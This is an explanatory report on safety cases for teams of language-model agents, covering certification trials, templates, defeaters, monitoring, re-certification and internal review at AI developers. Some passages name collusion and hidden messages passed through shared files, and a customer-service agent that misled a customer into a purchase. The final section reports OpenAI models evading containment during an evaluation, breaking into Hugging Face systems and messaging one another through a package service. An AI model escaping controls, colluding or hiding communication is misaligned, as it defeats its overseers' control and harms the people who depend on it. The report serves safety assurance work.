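Whether an agent keeps its progress between attempts can also change the conclusion. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous four-stage task. Suppose the agent fails all ten test attempts at each stage. If every failure in deployment sends the agent back to the start, these results support a claim that it has at most a 1 per cent chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If it keeps its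 progress after a failure, the same results support the claim for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a stage in deployment than in the test, which the test can't show.

### Rejecting rules

Suppose the certifier sets both budgets at 1 per cent and runs 459 trials of the coding agents under each rule. The results in this table are invented.

| Rule | Trials that collapsed | Trials with a needless loss | Decision |
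|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | Certify |
| Random | 2 | 1 | Reject |
| Vote | 0 | 14 | Reject |
| Poorest | 0 | 212 | Reject |
| Richest | 31 | 0 | Reject |

Under the poorest rule the agents finished every job, but the rule fails because they needlessly lost a member in almost half of the trials. For the random rule, the upper bound on the collapse rate at 99 per cent confidence is about 1.8 per cent, which is over budget. A certifier who compared only the observed rate of 0.4 per cent with the budget would approve it. The operator could ask for a larger trial of this rule, planned in advance and with new data.

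The table counts a needless loss whenever the remaining agents could still have reached the target. Chen's formal definition of exploitation covers only agents that the group loses because of their rank, such as the poorest. If a lottery removed the agent with 1 unit, that loss wouldn't count as exploitation, although the customer would lose just as much.

This leaves a gap in the algorithm. For example, three agents might have 4 units each and a target of 8. If nobody contributes in the first round, the lottery removes one agent, and the other two can then contribute their combined 8 units and finish. If this happened in every trial, the group would lose a third of its agents each time, but the certifier would record no collapse and, under Chen's definition, no exploitation.

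Chen's safety-case template would catch this, because it also requires the average number of survivors to stay above a floor stated for the deployment. The algorithm has the certifier estimate the number of survivors but never reject a rule based on that estimate. Two certifiers could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same trials, depending on whether they followed the template or the algorithm. The algorithm should include the floor among its inputs and reject rules whose estimate falls below it.

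Under the algorithm, the certifier must reject a rule if "long-run drift risk exceeds the monitoring bound", but the bound isn't among the inputs and there is no step for estimating drift. Drift could occur if agents that remember earlier jobs gradually learn that the smallest agent always goes first. A certifier could test for it by running many sequences of 50 jobs with the agents' memory switched on, then comparing the failure rate in the first ten jobs of each sequence with the rate in the last ten.

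### What the certifier returns

The result is a certified region, the set of rules that passed for one context and one model population. In the invented example, it contains only the all-or-nothing rule. It shouldn't include a rule just because it resembles a certified one. If the operator wanted to shut down two agents after the final round instead of all three, the certifier would have to test that rule separately.

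If no rule passes, the region is empty and the certifier refuses permission. The York guidance suggests changes an operator could make before trying again. When a system can't operate safely in its full domain, developers can narrow the domain, limit what the system does autonomously, or both. For example, a driverless shuttle whose long-range sensors have failed can carry its passengers to a safe place at low speed.

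The cluster's operator could narrow the domain by accepting only jobs that need 5 units or fewer, which either of the larger agents could finish alone. The poorest rule would still be flagged, because the group could still do without the agent with 1 unit. The operator could also limit the agents' autonomy by having software collect five-sixths of each agent's units, which adds up to exactly 10. The agents could then no longer hold back, but they also couldn't judge whether a job was worth the units. The operator would need to run new trials after either change.

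The certifier should also count the operator's attempts. If an operator submitted 20 rules that were all slightly over budget, and each had a 1 in 20 chance of passing, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one would pass. The certifier should also refuse to let anyone raise the budget after seeing the results, because that would be an even easier way to get a certificate.

### How York orders the steps

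Hawkins and colleagues divide their guidance for autonomous systems into eight stages:

1. Define the operating context.
2. Identify hazardous scenarios.
3. Describe what safe operation requires.
4. Turn that description into detailed safety requirements.
5. Check that the design can meet them.
6. Look for failures that the design itself could introduce.
7. Plan for operation outside the intended context.
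8. Verify the system by testing, formal proof or both.

Developers may go through the stages several times, because a later stage can reveal a hazard that an earlier one missed.

Chen's procedure follows the same broad order as York's. Both take the definition of acceptable risk as an input, describe the context early and rely on tests near the end. But Chen's algorithm has no real counterpart to York's second stage, which identifies hazards. For an office robot, the York team compares what is in the robot's path, what the robot believes is there and what it decides to do, and then looks for dangerous combinations. Chen's certifier starts with the hazard already chosen, which is that a consequence rule leads the group to collapse or to shift its losses onto one agent. A certifier who followed only Chen's algorithm would have no reason to test whether one agent could corrupt another's files.

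The seventh stage is missing too. Chen's contexts include only targets the group has enough resources to reach. If someone gave the cluster a job that needed 13 units, the agents would fail however well they cooperated. The consequence rule would then shut down some or all of them. York's approach, like the vehicle rules, would require the system to recognise such a job and respond safely, for example by returning it to the operator.

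The York guidance stops at deployment, whereas Chen's procedure also produces monitoring obligations. The guidance covers one autonomous system at a time, including its interactions with other systems, but not the additional safety problems of several systems working together. An operator of a multi-agent system could use York's stages to find the hazards and the limits of the operating context, then use Chen's trials to choose among rules for the hazards that depend on those rules.

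## What does a completed template for a multi-agent system contain?

Chen's one-page template has slots for a hazard, five claims, evidence, defeaters and monitoring obligations. It is meant to help a certifier explain, after the trials, why the failure rates justify deployment. The slots are useful, but the template leaves out the reasoning that connects them, so a team could fill in every slot without making an argument.

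### What each part is for

The hazard, H1, is that a group of agents collapses, or shifts its losses onto an exposed member, because of how the consequence rule interacts with the models. Stating it first shows the reader which failures the case covers. Chen also requires that the failure not come from any agent's objective. Operators should drop that condition, because the agents' goals also affect how often groups fail, and a customer loses just as much whatever the cause.

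The five claims are:

- **C1:** The certifier has measured the context, and the operator will deploy the same model versions that took part in the trials.
- **C2:** The certifier has worked out the rule's concentration, identity salience and incidence.
- **C3:** The rule avoids the combinations that proved hazardous for these agents in this context.
- **C4:** In the deployment's own trials, the collapse and exploitation rates are within budget, the average number of survivors is above a floor, and repeated use doesn't change the agents' behaviour beyond a set limit.
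- **C5:** The operator monitors the remaining risks after deployment.

C1 prevents an operator from testing one model and deploying another. C2 supplies the information needed to check for two warning signs in C3: a rule that targets the poorest agent when the others can do without it, and a rule that spreads the loss among agents prone to collapse. C4 contains the pass marks. C5 covers risks that trials can't settle in advance, such as agents working out a hidden target from past eliminations.

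The evidence slot holds the results that support the claims. Chen lists nine defeaters, including collusion, hidden communication and changes to the models or prompts. To address some of these, the monitoring obligations require the operator to measure the context again when resources change, track who gets eliminated, and seek a new certificate after changing the model, prompt or rule.

The operator must raise an alert if losses repeatedly fall on the same kind of agent, but this duty suits only some rules. The alert would sound constantly under the poorest rule, which always removes the poorest agent, and never under the all-or-nothing rule. It is most informative for a lottery or a vote, where such a pattern would be unexpected.

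### One page for the coding agents

In the invented trials of the three coding agents, only the all-or-nothing rule stayed within both failure budgets. The table fills in the template for that rule and adds an invented test for drift. The agents in this cluster keep notes from one job to the next.

| Part | Entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| H1: hazard | The agents fail to pool 10 units, or shift the loss onto the agent with 1 unit | – |
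| C1: context and models | Resources of 1, 5 and 6; Gini coefficient 0.28; group stakes 0.83; individual stakes 1.67; one dated model version for all three agents | Pass |
| C2: rule | All-or-nothing: low concentration, low identity salience, incidence 0 | Pass |
| C3: warning signs | The rule doesn't target the poorest agent, and the agents didn't prove prone to collapse | Pass |
| C4: collapse | 0 of 459 trials; budget 1% | Pass |
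| C4: exploitation | 0 of 459 trials; budget 1% | Pass |
| C4: survivors | Average 3.0; floor 2.9 | Pass |
| C4: drift | 60 sequences of 50 jobs, with notes kept. The first ten jobs included a collapse in 1 sequence, the last ten in 11. The limit was an increase of 3 sequences | **Fail** |
| C5: monitoring | Software logs every contribution and shutdown, and a named engineer reads the alerts | Pass |
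| Decision | Refuse permission | – |

The certifier must refuse because C4 requires the rule to meet all four limits. Suppose the agents' notes explain the drift. The agents had recorded that some agent always covered the shortfall in the last round, so each began to wait for the others, and in a few jobs nobody contributed enough.

The operator could fix this by erasing the notes after every job. All 459 trials began with empty memories, so they would match the changed deployment better than the original one. The certifier could then reconsider the rule using the existing results. But the agents would also forget anything useful they had learned about the code.

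### The missing argument

After reviewing 240 testing practices, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that the weak point for AI agents is the argument connecting evidence to claims. Without a sound argument, they warn, claims and evidence "create the appearance of assurance while leaving the inference unexamined".

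Chen's template has this weakness at every level. It names a hazard but never claims that the risk from it is acceptable. C1 and C2 record that the certifier completed a step, C4 is a decision rule, and C5 is a promise about the future. A reviewer could agree with all four and still not know how safe the cluster is supposed to be.

According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a top claim should identify the model versions, tasks, tools, operating domain, authority structure and acceptable risk. For the cluster with its notes erased, the claim might read: "When three agents running the named model version hold 1, 5 and 6 units and share coding jobs that need 10, at most 1 per cent of jobs end in collapse, and the software never shuts down one agent to save the others."

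Chen fills the evidence slot with benchmark results, such as the 228 contexts and the experiment on naming the poorest agent. Chen doesn't claim that these results carry over to other deployments, so the evidence slot for the cluster should contain its own 459 trials. The benchmark is still a good reason to look for certain failures. Chen also lists "cross-population robustness" as evidence, which is odd because one of the paper's main findings is that the safest rule depends on the model.

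Three of the cluster's four results under C4 contain only one real measurement, the collapse rate. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the operator shuts down everyone or no one, so exploitation in Chen's sense is impossible and the trials could not have found any. The number of survivors gives the same information as the collapse rate, because each trial ends with three survivors or none. A floor of 2.9 on the average number of survivors would allow 3.3 per cent of jobs to collapse, which is looser than the 1 per cent budget.

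This table supplies the missing links in Claims-Arguments-Evidence form, with the warrant that each one needs.

| Claim | Argument | Warrant |
|---|---|---|
| The risk from H1 is acceptable | Split the hazard into collapse and sacrifice, and limit each | The rule causes no other serious harm |
| The software never shuts down one agent to save the others | Derive this from the rule, which stops all three agents or none | The software follows the rule, and no agent can disable another in some other way, such as by filling its disk |
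| At most 1% of jobs like those in the trials end in collapse | Calculate an upper bound from 459 trials without a collapse | The trials are independent of one another |
| At most 1% of real jobs end in collapse | Substitute trial jobs for real ones | The two are alike in everything that affects how much agents contribute |
| The top claim stays true after deployment | Rely on monitoring | Someone notices a change and stops the cluster before it does much harm |

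Laying out the links shows where the team needs different evidence. The claim about sacrifice needs a test of the shutdown software and a check of each agent's permissions, and more games would add nothing. The claim about monitoring needs a timed drill in which an engineer receives an alert and stops the cluster.

Using trial jobs to stand in for real ones is the hardest link to defend. Richard and colleagues point out that the system tested, the test conditions, the sampled points and the measures each have to match real use. The cluster's team could check each in turn, and would probably find a mismatch in the measures, since a trial counts as a success once the agents pool 10 units, whereas a real job can get its 10 units and still produce broken code.

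### Defeaters without tests

Chen lists the defeaters but doesn't require the certifier to report what anyone did about them. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) suggests a ledger that marks each obligation as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed.

Huang shows why the last two categories matter with 456 recorded runs of a telecom customer-service agent. The benchmark's own scoring marked 231 runs as failures. Three further checking methods raised the number of flagged runs to 407, and each found problems that the earlier ones had missed. In one run, the agent read twice that a customer had data left, told the customer so, and then sold them a top-up whose only justification was that the data had run out. Huang doesn't treat the remaining 49 runs as safe, because they may contain problems that the available methods can't detect.

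Here is how the ledger might look for the coding agents, again with their notes erased.

| Defeater | Status | What the certifier could add |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden communication | Unaddressed | Change or withhold messages just before the agents contribute |
| Collusion | Unaddressed | Instruct two agents to work against the third |
| Adversarial framing | Unaddressed | Put text in a job that urges agents to hold back |
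| Larger coalitions | Established | Nothing, if the certificate covers exactly three agents and software blocks a fourth |
| Differences between trials and real jobs | Addressed but not established | Test in stages that come closer to real work |
| Changes to models, prompts or resources | Addressed but not established | Run new trials after a change |

Narrowing the top claim addresses larger coalitions but not hidden communication, because agents that share a codebase can leave messages in files or comments.

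*SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) provides a model for a communication test. The experimenters kept everything before an agent's decision the same, then gave the agent the real message, a placebo or no message. In one set-up with optional tasks, real messages raised the rate of rule violations by 16.4 percentage points compared with the placebo and 20.3 points compared with no message, so the content of the messages accounted for most of the effect. But real messages also raised safe completion by 74.2 points on tasks designed to require them, which means operators can't simply ban communication.

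The certifier could freeze the coding agents in the same way just before they contribute, which would measure the effect of the messages it knows about. To look for hidden messages, it would need to list every place where one agent can write and another can read, block each in turn, and see whether the contributions change.

Testing for collusion requires a deliberate attempt at it, because ordinary trials show only whether these agents happened to collude. Suppose the certifier tells the two larger agents to work together. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they can't get the smallest agent removed, but they can contribute 9 of their 11 units and refuse to add more. The smallest agent must then contribute its only unit or be shut down with the rest of the group. If it contributes, the template records a perfect result, even though the agent has nothing left for its own customer's work. The safety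 case should therefore limit the share of its resources that any agent has to give up.

### A safety case for a swarm of robots

Robotics researchers worked on a similar problem before language-model agents became common. A robot swarm's overall behaviour arises from many robots reacting to one another and to their surroundings, so nobody programs it directly. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method for building a safety case for such a swarm. It uses the example of a cloakroom at events with 50 to 10,000 guests, where robots collect, store and return people's jackets.

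The swarm method is adapted from *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), which covers a single machine-learning component. Its six stages are to set the scope, write the safety requirements, decide on the data and test environments, design the behaviour, verify it, and deploy the swarm. At every stage the team completes an argument pattern in Goal Structuring Notation, and together the six arguments form the safety case. The team therefore has to explain each step as it goes, which Chen's template never requires.

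The requirements apply to the swarm as well as to individual robots. For example, fewer than 10 per cent of the robots may stand still outside the delivery site at any moment, and fewer than five may call for a trained worker's help at once. The team also sets limits for a swarm with faults, allowing fewer than two high-impact collisions a day, compared with fewer than one in normal operation.

Some of the numbers are too precise to check. If a tenth of the robots lose all communication, the requirement allows high-impact collisions to increase by less than 0.1 per cent. Since the starting rate is below one a day, that means less than one extra collision in 1,000 days.

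Abeywickrama and colleagues had a safety engineer review the requirements, and they checked all but one in simulation. The simulation copied their laboratory, which measured 4 by 4 metres. One requirement is that robots slow to below 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of a guest. If a guest stood in the middle of that room, every robot would already be within 3 metres, so the simulation couldn't show robots slowing down as they approached. This problem could be recorded in the method's log of expected differences between testing and real use. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, a later work by Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, compares results from formal models, simpler and more realistic simulations, and real robots.

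The most valuable idea to borrow for the coding agents is the requirement for faulty operation. If either of the two larger agents crashes before contributing, the others can't reach 10 units, so the job fails and the operator shuts down the working agents too. None of Chen's other four rules would prevent this, and the problem would never appear in trials where every agent works. An AERoS-style requirement might be: "If one agent stops responding, the software returns the job and shuts down no working agent."

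Other parts of AERoS transfer less well. Percentages suit a swarm of 100 robots, where ten can fail and leave 90 working, but one failure among three coding agents is a third of the group. AERoS also assumes that engineers write fairly simple instructions and give them to many robots. The engineers can then describe a robot as moving between a few states and calculate how long it is likely to stay in each.

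A cloakroom robot also has no reason to save its battery by leaving the others to carry the jackets, whereas language-model agents may have competing goals and can change their behaviour after reading one sentence about who will lose. AERoS doesn't cover individual robots that learn, and it did not yet have a published worked example of the whole process.

### Closer attempts for language-model teams

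As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a completed safety case for a team of language-model agents. Richard and colleagues come closest, with four claims that such a case should support:

- **Composition:** the team has re-established at group level whatever it showed about each agent, and can explain any differences.
- **Interfaces:** testers can observe and describe what passes between the agents.
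- **Attribution and propagation:** testers can trace a failure to its origin and measure how errors spread.
- **Emergence:** testers can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the group.

These cover far more than Chen's single hazard, but they have no pass marks, and many of the suggested tests come from recent preprints that nobody has validated for military command. Richard and colleagues also cite a finding that the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the normal variation between runs. A certifier should therefore measure that variation before crediting a new rule with an improvement.

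Other papers suggest useful columns for the template. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) gives a medical example in which a system may offer medication advice only on evidence less than 60 minutes old. The example lists the claim alongside its evidence and the changes that would invalidate it. In the example safety case in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), the lowest-level claims identify where someone has taken responsibility, reduced a risk or accepted it. The cluster's team could likewise name a person responsible for every warrant, because usually no one takes responsibility for statements like "The trials resemble real jobs", even though everyone relies on them.

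C1 limits where an operator can use the template. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish three kinds of deployment: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share agreed rules, or agents meet in the open with no central authority. Only an organisation that governs every agent can fix all the model versions by itself. In a shared marketplace, the rules would have to require each member to declare its model and report changes. The trials would also need a representative mix of the members' models, as *Emergence World* (2026) recommends.

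### The same template for delegation and voting

Chen expects the method to work for other deployment rules, including delegation and voting, but develops only the consequence rule. For those other rules, the template's headings can stay the same, but most of the entries have to change because concentration, identity salience and incidence all describe who bears a loss.

Suppose a manager agent divides a software project among several coding agents, and three reviewer agents then vote on whether to accept each change to the code.

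| Part | Delegation | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A safety requirement gets lost between agents | The reviewers accept a harmful change |
| C1: context | Number of handovers; each agent's permissions | Number of reviewers; kinds of change they will see |
| C2: rule | Who may delegate to whom; who is responsible for the whole | Majority or unanimous approval; open or secret votes |
| C3: warning sign | No agent has authority over the finished product | All reviewers run on the same model |
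| C4: limits | Share of safety requirements missing from the finished work | Share of harmful changes accepted and of good changes rejected |
| Main defeater | A handover that reads well but is wrong | Reviewers with the same blind spot |

The warning sign for delegation comes from Srinivasan and colleagues, whose teams usually did better with a safety lead and a written safety specification.

The operator should set the limit for the whole delegation chain because losses compound. If each handover loses 2 per cent of the safety requirements, four handovers lose almost 8 per cent (1 − 0.98⁴). Richard and colleagues suggest introducing known faults at each handover and following them through the system. They also warn that a checking agent may catch a garbled message but miss a fluent one with the wrong content. For example, if "encrypt all customer records" became "encrypt all customer passwords",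 the coder would receive a clear but wrong instruction.

A voting rule needs limits on both the share of harmful changes it accepts and the share of good ones it blocks, because a rule that stops more harmful changes may also block more good ones. Suppose each of three reviewers wrongly accepts 10 per cent of harmful changes and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good ones. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote gets 2.8 per cent of each kind wrong. Requiring all three to approve lets through only 0.1 per cent of harmful changes but blocks 27 per cent of good ones. If the reviewers all make the same mistakes, both rules let through 10 per cent of harmful changes, and the extra reviewers add no protection.

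The certifier can test the reviewers by planting harmful changes and recording each reviewer's vote separately, before the reviewers see one another's answers. It should also record what the agents do before they vote. In the games that Chen's GPT-5.1 agents failed under the voting rule, they were already holding back their units before the first vote, so a safety case based only on the votes would have missed the start of the problem.

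## What changes should void the certificate?

In the worked example, the all-or-nothing rule could pass when the three coding agents had 1, 5 and 6 units, the job needed 10, there was one model version, and notes were erased after every job. If the operator changes any of these, the 459 trials no longer apply to the running cluster. Chen's template therefore requires a new certificate after a change to the model, the prompt, the rule or the orchestration (the software that runs the agents and passes information between them). The template treats resources separately. The examples in this table are invented.

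| What changes | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The new version prefers to let others contribute first | More than 1% of jobs collapse |
| Prompt | Someone adds "Avoid wasting compute" | Agents hold back units and the pool falls short |
| Orchestration | A software update stops erasing the notes | Agents learn to wait for one another, and the drift returns |
| Rule | To save agents, the operator shuts down only the one with the fewest units left | The two larger agents can sacrifice the smallest |
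| Resources | The largest agent lends 2 of its 6 units to another project | The group has exactly 10 units, so every agent must give all it has |

Chen is inconsistent about resources. The main text requires a new certificate when resources change, but the template only requires the operator to measure the context again. Measuring again takes a minute of arithmetic, and in the last example it would show that the cluster has moved outside the conditions of the trials, but not whether the agents still cooperate there. An operator whose resources vary from day to day should ask the certifier to test the expected combinations at the start.

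Even an ordinary model upgrade can greatly affect safety. When Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Haiku, it recommended Claude Haiku 4.5 as the replacement. Chen tested both and found that, under the worst rule, the average share of agents eliminated rose from 19 per cent with the old model to 46 per cent with the new one. The all-or-nothing rule stayed at zero, and none of the other four rules became safer.

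Changes around the model can be harder to notice. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the underlying models:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default setting for how much the agent reasons.
- On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it at every turn, so the agent forgot why it was doing things.
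- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100.

The memory bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and engineers took over a week to find the cause. The length instruction passed several weeks of internal testing before broader tests showed a 3 per cent drop for two models. These tests measured the quality of the agent's work, not its safety, but a certificate that named only the model version would have stayed valid throughout. The first change isn't clearly on Chen's list either, so a certificate should also record settings such as reasoning effort.

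### When the supplier changes the model

The operator controls its own prompts and rules but usually rents its models from a supplier. It can pin a model version, test the next version before switching, or suspend the certificate until it has tested the version the supplier now provides.

Pinning means asking the supplier for one fixed version. It takes almost no effort at first, but it only postpones the problem, and the operator misses any improvements in newer versions. Microsoft lets customers of its cloud service refuse automatic upgrades, but their deployments stop working when the version retires. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. On 30 September 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it did so on 30 November. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, customers using the original GPT-5 version got six months'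 notice of its shutdown on 11 December. Some suppliers redirect requests to another model instead of letting them fail. In October, Google announced that it was automatically sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. An operator whose certificate covered only 3.7 Flash would have been running an uncertified model without knowing it if it had missed the announcement.

A pinned version can also change without an announcement. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checked 189 model services every hour for just over four months and found 37 likely changes. Their method sends the letter "x" and records the probabilities the model assigns to possible first tokens of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so a statistical test compares their averages over time. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks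 would cost 14 cents a year.

The method works only with services that reveal these probabilities. Of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, 23 per cent did so. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes an alternative that needs only the model's answers. It uses prompts on which a tiny change in the model noticeably shifts the answers. Neither method shows whether a change affects safety. New hardware at the supplier can set off the first method, so an operator should respond by questioning the supplier and running new trials, instead of assuming the cluster has become dangerous.

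Testing before a switch gives the best evidence, but the operator has to pay for the trials and finish them in time. Microsoft lets customers try a new version in a separate deployment and gives them at least two weeks' notice before it becomes the default. Completing the 299 failure-free trials needed for a 1 per cent budget would take about 21 trials a day for two weeks, or five a day for 60 days. The operator may also be unable to repeat the old test exactly. Chen set the "temperature", which controls how random a model's choices are, to 0.7 for most of the models, but Anthropic's newer models reject custom values for it.

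Suspension is the safest response to an unannounced change if the work can wait. A ten-day suspension would delay about 67 jobs in a cluster that handles 200 a month. If those jobs included security patches for a hospital, the delay could put patients at risk. The operator therefore needs a fallback that the certifier has already tested, such as software that collects a fixed share of units from each agent.

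The sensible policy for most operators is to pin the version, check it every hour, and start testing its successor as soon as the supplier releases it. They can then reserve suspension for unannounced changes. An operator that runs a downloadable model on its own machines avoids most of this trouble, but has to maintain the machines and look for weaknesses in the model.

### Safety cases that update with live measurements

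A written safety case can be out of date within weeks of approval. Several researchers want to connect its claims to live data so that software detects when a claim has lost its support. Lee and colleagues describe a dynamic safety-case management system that ties each claim to "safety performance indicators", which are continually updated measurements, and partly automates revisions to the case. For the coding agents, the claim about collapse could be tied to a running count of failed jobs.

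Lee and colleagues' own pattern for continuous evolution, in which a team compares each new version with the old one, also uses live indicators. The team must show that the indicators are within preset limits and that the new version is not significantly worse, and must record who approved the update. Lee and colleagues did not use this pattern in their case study of government tenders, and they warn that a constant flow of evidence could overwhelm the people and tools that process it.

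The comparison with the previous version is also too lenient by itself. Suppose the old model collapsed in none of 299 trials and the new one collapsed in four of 299. The new rate of 1.3 per cent is over the 1 per cent budget, but the difference isn't statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Each update in a series could be slightly worse than the last without failing the comparison. The team should therefore also test every version against the original budget.

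Zhao's AAAI paper, *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, automates more of the work. Its Composable Assurance Framework stores each safety claim as a machine-readable record containing the claim's measurement, its evidence and a cryptographic fingerprint of the file the claim describes. If someone changes the file, the fingerprint no longer matches, and the software rechecks only the claims that depend on that file.

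Zhao illustrates this with a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. Its rate of factual errors rises from 2 to 5 per cent in a sample of 1,000 live answers. The operator's policy is to alert engineers at 3 per cent and automatically restore the previous version above 4 per cent. But Zhao attributes the rise to users asking about topics that the documents cover poorly, and the previous version would probably do no better on them. An automatic response is useful only if it suits the cause, and the cause can't be determined from the error rate alone.

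The framework would also save less work for a group of agents. One of Zhao's example rules gives a combination of two models the lower of their robustness scores, but a group can do worse than its weakest member, as the pair of driving models did. The claim about collapse therefore has to depend on every agent's model and prompt and on the rule, so changing any of them means repeating the group trials. The software could still leave unrelated claims alone, such as the one about how quickly an engineer answers an alert.

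All of this work leaves some decisions to people. Zhao suggests that an expert sign off on matters that are hard to measure, such as an ethical review. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting software renew the evidence for low-impact claims and leaving high-stakes ones to people. Its example is a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store. The software reopens a claim for review if confidence in it falls below a threshold. After a change, an analysis sorts the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain.

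This division of labour seems right for the coding agents too. Software can count collapses and replace an old figure with a new one, but a person still has to judge whether the trial jobs resemble the real ones.

There is little practical experience. Zhao built a prototype and one illustrative case. Abeywickrama and colleagues built only the pre-deployment part, a tool that redraws the safety argument when the results of certain mathematical checks change. Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, tried a simpler system for agents that office workers build themselves. They had seen the need for it in an aerospace company's legal department, where nobody could say how they would find out if an agent stopped working properly.

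Levy and Berger's prototype checks whether an agent can still reach its documents and tools, whether its output has the right form, and whether someone is responsible for it. It gave the expected answer in all six test scenarios, but Levy and Berger wrote both the scenarios and the expected answers. Usefully, it reports "unknown" when it can't access the evidence, rather than reporting that there is no problem. The prototype is itself a language model, so it can degrade in the same ways as the agents it checks.

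*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of AI systems that predict how their surroundings will respond to their actions, likewise found little direct evidence on automatic re-certification. It warns that a system can adapt successfully to new conditions but no longer be safe.

### How many failures should set off an alarm?

An operator that accepts a failure rate of 1 per cent must expect some failures. Suppose it counts them in batches of 100 jobs, which is two weeks' work for the cluster. The table gives our calculation of how often different alarms would go off, assuming that jobs fail independently.

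| Alarm goes off at | True rate still 1% (false alarm) | True rate now 2% | True rate now 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure | 63% | 87% | 99% |
| 2 failures | 26% | 60% | 96% |
| 3 failures | 8% | 32% | 88% |
| 4 failures | 1.8% | 14% | 74% |

With 24 batches a year, an alarm at the first failure would go off in about 15 of them even if nothing had changed, and engineers would soon stop taking it seriously. An alarm at four failures would go off falsely about once every two years. It would detect a rise to 5 per cent within two batches 93 per cent of the time, but by then about ten jobs would have failed. It would usually miss a rise to 2 per cent, double the accepted rate.

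The operator could use two alarms. After two failures, an engineer reads the logs, and after four, the cluster stops. If a single failure could hurt a patient, someone should investigate every failure, regardless of the statistics.

The team can also watch for warning signs of failure, as vehicle regulators are trying to do for crashes. If the agents are learning to wait for one another, their first-round contributions will probably fall before any job collapses. Under an anonymous rule, the operator should look for signs that agents have worked out the hidden target.

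### What counts as a small change?

Frequent renewal can make each review worse. If a cluster that fails only once in 1,000 jobs had to pass the 299-trial test every month, it would have only about a 3 per cent chance of passing every test in a year. The operator would learn to treat refusals as bad luck and ask for another test. Reviewers would tire too, and might start to accept cases as casually as officials accepted the Nimrod's. Levy and Berger note that frequent checks find problems sooner but cost more and produce more noise, so they recommend stricter checks for agents that do more important work.

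*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests first analysing the impact of every safety-relevant change. A minor change may need only targeted tests, but a change to a system's physical authority, its exposure to hazards or its core behaviour may require re-evaluating the whole system.

It is hard to tell whether a change is minor, and the number of words changed is a poor guide. Anthropic's length instruction was only two sentences long, and the company has since said it will run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Chen's naming experiment changed only one sentence, and the effect was large.

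A better test is whether the agents could notice the change. If their model, settings, prompts, tools, permissions, memory and resources are identical, and the same things happen to them after a failure, then the group trials still apply. Software can check most of this by comparing files. For the coding agents, that gives three levels of response:

- **No renewal:** the operator changes the colours on the engineers' dashboard.
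- **A targeted test:** the operator moves the alerts to a new messaging service, so the engineers repeat the timed shutdown drill but the agents play no new games.
- **New group trials:** the operator changes the model, a setting, the rule or any sentence that the agents read.

The operator and the certifier should agree on this list before deployment, because an operator in a hurry has a reason to call every change small. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on software written by AI agents, recommends keeping a version history of the safety argument that names its owners and the conditions that would invalidate it, with accountable people keeping authority over consequential decisions. The certificate should also have an expiry date, since the real jobs may gradually diverge from those in the trials even if the operator changes nothing.

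## Who reviews AI safety cases now, and who can refuse deployment?

At the largest AI developers, usually only the company can block a model before its release. Outside evaluators may examine the company's safety argument and publish an opinion, but they can't stop the release. No law in force in the European Union or the United States requires an accepted safety case before a general-purpose AI model is released, although new vehicle rules will require a safety case for driverless cars.

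### Review inside OpenAI

OpenAI tightened its internal reviews after its models broke into systems at Hugging Face in July 2026. The models were undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation and got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages by writing files to an internal service for software packages. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a review held only before release would not have covered it.

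OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, therefore deals with training. It argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". The Chinese financial journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the review process:

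1. The training team writes a case that covers the model's alignment training, its containment and the monitoring of its behaviour.
2. Someone outside the team writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The team must respond.
3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
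4. During the run, software pauses training if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. If a new problem could invalidate the case, such as a security hole, OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run.

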